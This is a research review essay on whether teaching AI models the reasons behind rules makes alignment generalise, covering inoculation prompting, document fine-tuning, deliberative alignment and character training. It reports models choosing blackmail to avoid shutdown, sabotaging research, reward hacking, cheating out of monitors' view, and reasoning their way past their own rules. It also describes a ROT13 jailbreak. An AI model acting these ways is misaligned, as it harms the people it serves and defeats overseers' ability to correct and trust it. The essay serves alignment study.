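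Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. In supervised fine-tuning, the push to make a token more probable is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a 1% chance of starting the answer to an English question. If the prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, that chance might rise to 95%, and 1 − *p* would fall from 0.99 to 0.05. The model can then fit the training data without becoming more inclined to speak Spanish in general.

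One of their experiments supports this account. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt identified it as Bob. After that, adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts stopped it from learning to speak Spanish in general, much as the explicit prompt had. The method worked less well with capitals and a character called Alice.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to confounded features. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience deserved a 3 or 4 and every other review a 2 or less. The test data had the opposite pattern. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on ambience and did badly. A model whose training prompts told it to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the lost accuracy.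 Prompts that named an irrelevant feature worked much less well.

In the odd-one-out experiments, agents came to rely on whichever feature their explanations named. Here, naming a feature in the training prompt had the opposite effect, because the prompt was absent from the test. The model could learn to attend to ambience when prompted and stop when the prompt was removed.

Wichers and colleagues also found that the more strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined, which fits the idea that surprise is what matters. The fifth case fits less well, because none of the prompts got a model without instruction training to cheat on programming tests, yet using them in training still reduced the cheating it learned. Exact wording can also matter. When the unwanted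 behaviour was agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

If surprise explains these results, the prompt only has to make the behaviour expected, not justify it. Asking for insecure code for a security class does both, while "You are a malicious, evil assistant" only makes bad behaviour expected. So the security-class result is weak evidence that the model understood why teaching makes insecure code acceptable.

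The unwanted behaviour may also still be there. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts about writing code could bring back the broad misbehaviour, even though these prompts weren't used in training and didn't ask for misbehaviour.

### Testing whether a model believes its documents

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the prompts used in training. A developer who could instill the same reason in advance, through documents, might also protect a model during later training. The model would have to believe the documents, not just be able to repeat them.

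*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) measured the depth of a model's belief by testing whether it affects related tasks as well as direct questions, whether it survives challenges and the model's own scrutiny, and whether it looks, inside the network, like something the model really knows. Synthetic document fine-tuning did well on all three measures. Stating the fact in a prompt or editing the network directly produced shallower changes, which failed under scrutiny or didn't work reliably. The experiments covered isolated facts, not beliefs about what is right.

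In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to implant a belief of that kind about reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. One was an invented magazine article from 2035 about how the AI industry had learned to welcome systems that find loopholes. They then trained Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

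They then adapted Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality and robustness. In one, they had another language model argue against the belief over several turns. In another, they told the model in its prompt that it had just been trained on something false. The trained model expressed the belief more often than the original model on every kind of test. It also viewed actual examples of reward hacking more favourably, whether they were presented as its own work or another model's.

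### A belief that failed to protect

Next, Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reward hack. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt described two ways to cheat: stopping the program before the tests ran, or copying the expected answers into the code. Models that learned to cheat ended up doing so nearly all the time.

Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, where higher is worse. Eight came from conversations in which another AI probed for bad behaviour. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague to gain influence.

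The documents made the problem worse. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four training runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. An inoculation prompt with much the same message, used during the reinforcement learning, kept the scores of models that started without the documents close to those of models that never cheated.

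Part of the difference existed before the models learned to cheat. The documents alone raised the score for the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons Jose and Stastny couldn't establish. The table omits that scenario.

| Earlier training | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents about reward hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

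On this measure, learning to cheat worsened the model trained on documents about four times as much as the model trained without them. When the model trained on documents was given a version of the problems it couldn't cheat on, it reached only 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to cheat. The increase without documents was small, so there was little misalignment for the documents to prevent. The evidence that the documents did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they failed to help.

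### Why a model can recite a belief without following it

In Jose and Stastny's explanation, the model's pretraining text presumably linked reward hacking with untrustworthy AI, and this link makes a model that learns to cheat behave badly in other ways. Their documents added a favourable view of reward hacking without removing the older link. This changed what the model said about reward hacking, but the older link still determined what else it learned when it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents even strengthened that link. The magazine article, for example, defends reward hacking but begins by describing it as a warning sign.

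To test this explanation, they wrote about 19,000 documents stating that AI systems that reward hack tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. The original model did not strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialism. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had a large effect on its own. So documents can influence what a model learns from later training, at least when they don't have to override an existing association.

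This control shows that documents can affect later learning. The older association still may not have caused the failure, because the two sets of documents also differed in other ways. Jose and Stastny mention differences in how precisely the documents frame their message and how broad the target concept is.

The reason in the documents may also have fitted poorly with what the model went on to do. In the magazine article, a good AI system finds a loophole and tells its developers about it, whereas during reinforcement learning the model exploited the loophole to pass the tests. Someone who believes that reporting loopholes is helpful has no reason to approve of exploiting them for gain. The model did come to view actual cheating more favourably, so this mismatch can't be the full explanation, but Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific ways of cheating might have worked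 better.

More training might also change the result. Two hundred million tokens is far more than earlier researchers needed to implant a fact, but it is a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses, and probably small compared with what a developer would use to teach a model its constitution. Jose and Stastny also tested only one model and one set of programming problems, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

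Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in how researchers test models' beliefs. Berglund and colleagues had found that models could state what a chatbot does long before they could reliably do it themselves. Jose and Stastny's model did more than state its belief. It defended the belief in debate and applied it to related tasks, but those results did not predict what it would learn from cheating. A developer who wants to know whether documents will protect a model during later training would have to put a copy through similar training and see how it behaves.

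## Teaching reasons in the alignment training of deployed models

Jose and Stastny added their documents to a finished model from another developer. A company that trains its own models can include reasons at every stage, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both described doing so. The companies' results come from the kind of model that people use, but companies usually change several things at once, so it is harder to tell which change produced a result.

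### Reasoning from a written policy

Most safety training for chatbots has been behavioural teaching. The developer writes a policy, people or other models use it to judge responses, and the chatbot learns from those judgements without seeing the policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some common failures to this approach, because the chatbot has to infer the standard from labelled examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves it unreliable in borderline cases.

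Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the policy itself. The developers start with a model that reasons before it answers and has had no safety training. They give it requests along with the relevant part of the policy, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer, so nobody has to write these by hand. A judge model that is also given the policy filters out poor responses. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining responses, so it has to learn to recall the policy. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with rewards from the same judge.

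One example shows how this could help in an unfamiliar situation. A user asked OpenAI's o1 how to take payments on an adult website without the police being able to trace them. The request was written in ROT13, a code that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the user told o1 not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, wrote that the user was trying to trick it, and cited the policy against helping people break the law. It then refused. The coded message contained none of the English phrases that would trigger a refusal in a model that had only learned to refuse certain phrases.

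OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment generalises strongly to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. It also reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. But o1 differs from those models in many other ways, including its long reasoning before it answers, so this comparison can't show how much learning the policy helped.

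*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of teaching reasons. It starts from the finding that models trained on bare refusals, such as "I'm sorry", often fail against new kinds of jailbreak (a request worded to get around safety training). Training models to reason from written guidelines before answering made them significantly more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

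A policy can also help even if the model never sees it. In *Specalign* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues used sets of rules drawn from OpenAI's published specification to generate pairs of responses, one that followed the rules and one that broke them. They trained three open models to prefer the responses that followed the rules. Average scores for following the rules rose from 0.73 to 0.80, from 0.89 to 0.93 and from 0.83 to 0.92. Those gains came from better examples, so to show the benefit of teaching the policy itself, a model taught the policy would have to outperform one trained on examples like these.

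### Other languages and missing rules

Unseen languages are a useful test because a model that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Olmo complied with none of the harmful requests from one test set in English, but with 13.7% of them when they were translated. Llama, however, was most vulnerable in English.

Training on reasoning doesn't automatically close such gaps. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a five-week project that built on about 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning. Translating the reasoning worked better than training only in English, often even on English tests. If the model had learned a principle independent of language, the language of the reasoning should have mattered less. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model can learn a reason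 partly as a pattern of words.

Another limitation is that a policy may not give the reasons for its rules. A model can then refuse a request because the policy forbids it, without knowing why the policy does so. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi compares the method to telling a person to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. This works well if the manual is right and the person broadly shares its authors' aims, but otherwise it could make things worse. Zvi also notes that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models without deliberative alignment, so attackers would probably find new ones that target the model's reasoning.

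A reader's comment on Zvi's post describes a machine whose manual states a pressure limit but not the margin of safety its engineers built in. In an emergency, an experienced operator may have to exceed the limit to prevent something far worse. An AI would have no basis for deciding when to do this if it knew only the limit, but it might if it also knew what the limit was for.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

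Anthropic's work began with a failure in an unfamiliar situation. In 2025 it published tests in which models worked with a fictional company's emails. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests learned from the emails that an executive was about to have it wiped, and that he was having an affair. Models from across the industry, including Claude 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

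Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of Claude's training had accidentally encouraged this. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in its safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas the tests required the model to use tools and act on its own. They think the model treated the prompt in that setting as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in the science fiction in its pretraining data.

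In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it gave the AI another name. The safety training seems to have become partly tied to the Claude character, so it had less effect when the model played a different one.

### The same choices with fuller reasons

The obvious remedy, training on similar situations, helped only a little. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 responses, or 30 million tokens, in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misaligned choices across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the model that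 Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning worked even less well, apparently because that model also judged these situations poorly.

They then changed how Sonnet 4 wrote the responses by adding a paragraph to its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In the most effective version, they told the model to think about the role of AI in the world, admit uncertainty, act transparently, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted this paragraph before training. Models trained on these responses made misaligned choices about 3% of the time, or about 1% when trained on 85 million tokens.

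| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good responses to similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Responses written with the extra paragraph, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' messages | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

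The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 responses in each set.

The experiment compares brief reasons with fuller ones, since even the plainer responses included some reasons. In one plainer response, an AI that assesses damage to boats has a chance to sabotage a competing system. It writes at length about its goals, then declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a response written with the extra paragraph, an AI that could falsify performance records goes through its obligations one by one. It also objects that the measure of its performance is unfair and looks for a proper way to challenge it. All of these reasons were in the visible response, because the model's private reasoning was turned off.

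### Advice for someone else's dilemma

The most striking result came from training data in which a user asked the AI for advice about an ethically difficult situation and the AI itself faced no temptation.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid describes attacks that move faster than human analysts can respond. The grid's rules require human approval for any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of capacity, because an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number and says people who know the grid should decide. It asks what caused the earlier blackout and suggests letting automated systems take small, reversible steps while humans approve larger ones.

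Three million tokens of such advice improved Sonnet 4's behaviour on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests as much as 85 million tokens of closely matched scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures.

This is strong evidence that training can carry over to very different situations. None of these examples showed an AI with something at stake choosing not to act badly, so the model can't have copied the right action from a similar case. It must have applied something it learned from advising others to its own choices, and a principle such as "don't evade legitimate oversight" would apply to both.

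To produce the advice data, Claude turned sections of Anthropic's constitution into scenarios and improved the users' messages. It then answered the messages with an added prompt encouraging it to follow the constitution. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant section of the constitution as closely as possible. Without this last step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%, not much lower than with no extra training.

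That result complicates the case for teaching reasons. The answers before rewriting were already advice about ethical dilemmas from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so they very probably contained reasons too, but those reasons did little good. The improvement came from something the final rewrite added, which could have been better reasons, closer agreement with the constitution or a different tone.

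### Other explanations for the improvement

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the responses matter more than the actions. But the better responses were new texts, so they differed from the plainer ones in wording, length and attitude as well as in how well they explained the choice. No version removed only the reasons and kept the rest of the text the same.

One rival explanation is that a model learns more from text it finds improbable. Tan and colleagues used the same idea to explain inoculation prompting. The plainer responses came from the model itself, so it already found them fairly probable. If a model trained on a random sample of its own responses, the updates would cancel out on average and it would learn nothing. Removing the bad responses leaves only a weak push towards the good ones. Responses written with an extra paragraph that the researchers later delete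 are less probable, so they change the model more. Rewriting the advice would have a similar effect.

Kutasov and colleagues report a result in their appendix that supports this explanation. During training, they placed a "ruthless" prompt, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, before very well-behaved responses. This prompt normally makes misbehaviour more likely, but adding it made the training reduce misbehaviour by more. For example, if the prompt lowered the chance of the first word of a principled refusal from 80% to 30%, the push towards that word would rise from 0.2 to 0.7. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, and the prompt contains no reason to behave well.

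Surprise can't be the full explanation, because the content of a response still determines what the model learns. Random text would be very surprising but would teach nothing about ethics. Surprise could still explain why some good responses taught the model much more than others.

More diverse training data is another possible explanation. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on chats in which users made harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed to use. Scores on the honeypots (tests that tempt a model to misbehave, such as the blackmail scenario) improved faster than with the original chats, by a small but significant margin. The added material made the training situations more varied, as scattering the coins did in CoinRun, but gave no reasons for good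 behaviour.

These explanations could all be partly true. The advice data, for example, may have worked because it was surprising to the model, covered a wide range of situations and explained its principles well. This recipe worked much better than simply filtering the model's own responses, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

### Documents and stories about the AI's character

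If models misbehave because they were trained on text about badly behaved AI systems, training them on text about better ones might help. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model (one with pretraining but no chat training) on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI systems that followed the constitution, and then on ordinary chats. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other tests. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the chats alone.

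A larger collection described the constitution in many formats, including invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some documents criticised the constitution, to make the collection more like real writing. Training on more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which gave more weight to positive stories, reduced it from 65% to 19%. These starting rates are higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments, which was an average over three tests of a finished model.

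The amount of text was only about one and a half times what Jose and Stastny used when they tried and failed to protect a model with documents. Blackmail was still falling as Kutasov and colleagues increased the collection to 350 million tokens, so more text might reduce it further.

Training on documents also taught models the constitution better than training on chats with the same content. The advantage was clear on tests of factual recall and made-up answers, and smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents and learn how to use them mainly from chats. A model trained on chats that state new facts may also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about them.

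The researchers worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. Across their experimental models, those that remembered it better also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging, but models trained on more text probably improved on all these measures, so the correlation doesn't show that remembering the constitution caused the better behaviour. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, which was released later.

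The stories are the hardest part to interpret because they give reasons by narrating a character's thoughts, but also demonstrate good behaviour and change the model's expectations of how AI characters act. Many showed an AI dealing calmly with difficult conversations, setting boundaries and managing self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues can't say whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked. If any such stories would have worked, the model may have learned what sort of character it is but little about why particular actions are right.

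The character explanation can also explain the advice results. A model that learns to give careful, principled advice might infer that it is a careful, principled assistant, and act accordingly when it faces a dilemma of its own. This could happen even if the model didn't connect the specific reasons in the advice with the new situation.

### Persistence and the limits of the tests

Document training comes early, so later reinforcement learning could undo it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning, and the other three trained on constitutional documents and then received different kinds of fine-tuning. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The benefits of the documents and good examples lasted throughout this training, and the combination produced a better model than reinforcement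 learning alone.

This is a fairly easy test of durability, because the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when training encourages it.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 and later models with newer methods, including constitutional documents and high-quality examples. We would expect this pattern if reasons generalise better than narrow demonstrations. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are different models, and Anthropic made many other changes to its safety training between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, so the comparison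 is only suggestive.

Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate may also be due to the model recognising when it was being tested. In a discussion of the forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a reader suggests that training so close to the tests made the model better at this. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test might not behave well elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues list other limits. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their tests of agentic misalignment, but those tests cover only certain scenarios, so the model could still take other harmful actions. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and the methods might work less well on more capable ones. The researchers don't fully understand why documents work better than chats. Other companies may get different results with their own models and training systems.

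OpenAI got different results in the early experiments reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Midtraining is an extra training stage that usually comes between pretraining and later fine-tuning. Documents that favoured aligned behaviour affected the model on tests that resembled those documents. On chat tests that resembled them less, aligned and misaligned documents both left the model somewhat better than no extra documents did. On tests where the model acted on its own, neither kind made a detectable difference.

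If the content of the documents had been shaping the model's character, the aligned and misaligned ones should have had different effects. The companies used different documents, models and tests, so the conflict with Anthropic's results has no obvious single cause. The conflict does at least show that training on documents about good AI doesn't reliably improve how a model acts.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its constitution

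A harder test of durability is to reward a model for exactly what its constitution forbids. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They first trained the model to behave consistently as a written constitution describes, which is called character training. Their constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The original model rarely showed the last two preferences, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

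The researchers wrote three versions of the constitution. One gave only the rules, and another said that the model must follow them because its constitution assigns them. The third derived the other four rules from the pro-America one. For example, it said that the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The researchers trained each model on documents about its constitution, then on responses that followed it, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that checked for compliance.

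After training, all three models nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, and those given a motivation could repeat it. But on a version of the agentic misalignment tests, the two models whose rules had no underlying value took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the one whose rules rested on a value took them about as often. Training on a constitution therefore didn't produce the improvement that Anthropic had found with Claude. The third model's slight advantage is weak evidence that the value helped, because each constitution had only one training run.

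Next, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while still penalising them for answering the plain versions. On new requests in this format, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% after 60 steps of training. The models with character training reached 60% by then and had almost matched the original model after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but they still reached 65%.

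Teaching the reasons for the rules made little difference, and the three models became about equally harmful. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted for about as long as the others, so the delay didn't depend on having that rule or a reason for it.

In 92% of their harmful answers, the models first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. This suggests they hadn't simply forgotten the rules. One reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". When asked about using stolen credit card details, the model with assigned rules argued that the crime was non-lethal, and the model with value-grounded rules argued that the user only wanted an analysis. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Reinforcement learning had taught the models which answer to give, and they explained away their rules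 to give it. Reminding them of the constitution still left their rate of harmful answers far above the original.

In a second experiment, both the original model and the models with character training learned to cheat on programming tasks. The original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new tasks. Adding questions about the constitution to the training, including some about not gaming a metric, didn't reduce cheating in the character-trained models. On one set of tasks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by these models than by the original model. Khursheed and colleagues cite similar work by Colognese and Ward, in which models trained to oppose cheating were more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning once they had learned to cheat.

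Some effects of the character training lasted in other settings. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on simple writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that earns points for phrases like "grateful". After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied hardly any more than before, whereas the original model lied more. The new rewards therefore did the most damage to behaviour close to what they rewarded. Some of the damage did spread, since every model became more likely to take harmful actions in the agentic misalignment tests after learning to answer harmful requests.

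These results count against the idea that any reason will make good behaviour more durable, but they are weaker evidence about good reasons. "America's lead depends on trust" is an odd basis for avoiding harm, and later training often weakened the models' preference for America, which was the foundation of the other rules. The rewards were also unusually direct, since half of each batch of requests was in the format where harmful answers earned a reward. The experiment used one fairly small model and adjusted only a limited set of added weights. Anthropic supported the research and employs one of the researchers, so the experiment wasn't fully independent of the company.

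Milder pressure can also undo this kind of training. Khursheed and colleagues cite experiments by Baines and colleagues in which a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data erased the effects of midtraining on alignment.

### Which values spread

Teaching a model one value often changes its other behaviour in surprising ways. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

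Liu and colleagues studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They fine-tuned four open models on examples of one value at a time, using two training methods, and tested each resulting model on 11,188 scenarios where two values conflicted. Their score measures how much training changes the rate at which a model favours a value, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. For example, if a model favours honesty in 60% of the conflicts that involve it, and in 80% after training on kindness, the score is 0.5, because the rate rose by half the distance to 100%. If the rate instead fell from 60% to 30%, the score would be −0.5, because it fell by half the distance to zero.

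They then tried to predict these effects before training. One method compared written descriptions of the values, on the assumption that training on a value would also strengthen others with similar descriptions. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match in ranking. The best methods compared what happened inside the model when it processed responses that supported or opposed each value. These reached 0.45, about half of the 0.89 maximum possible for this kind of method.

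The software that compared the descriptions did substantially better with examples of responses that supported or opposed a value, so the software wasn't the only reason for the descriptions' low score. Two values can therefore sound alike in a constitution but affect a model quite differently, and values whose descriptions have little in common may be closely linked inside the model.

Liu and colleagues' results show why a sensible explanation of a value might fail to have the expected effect. Someone writing a constitution chooses reasons that connect its principles in a way that makes sense to people, but training acts on the connections the model already has, and a developer can't find those by reading the constitution. They taught values through examples, though, so their results don't show how far a value would spread if a developer explained it.
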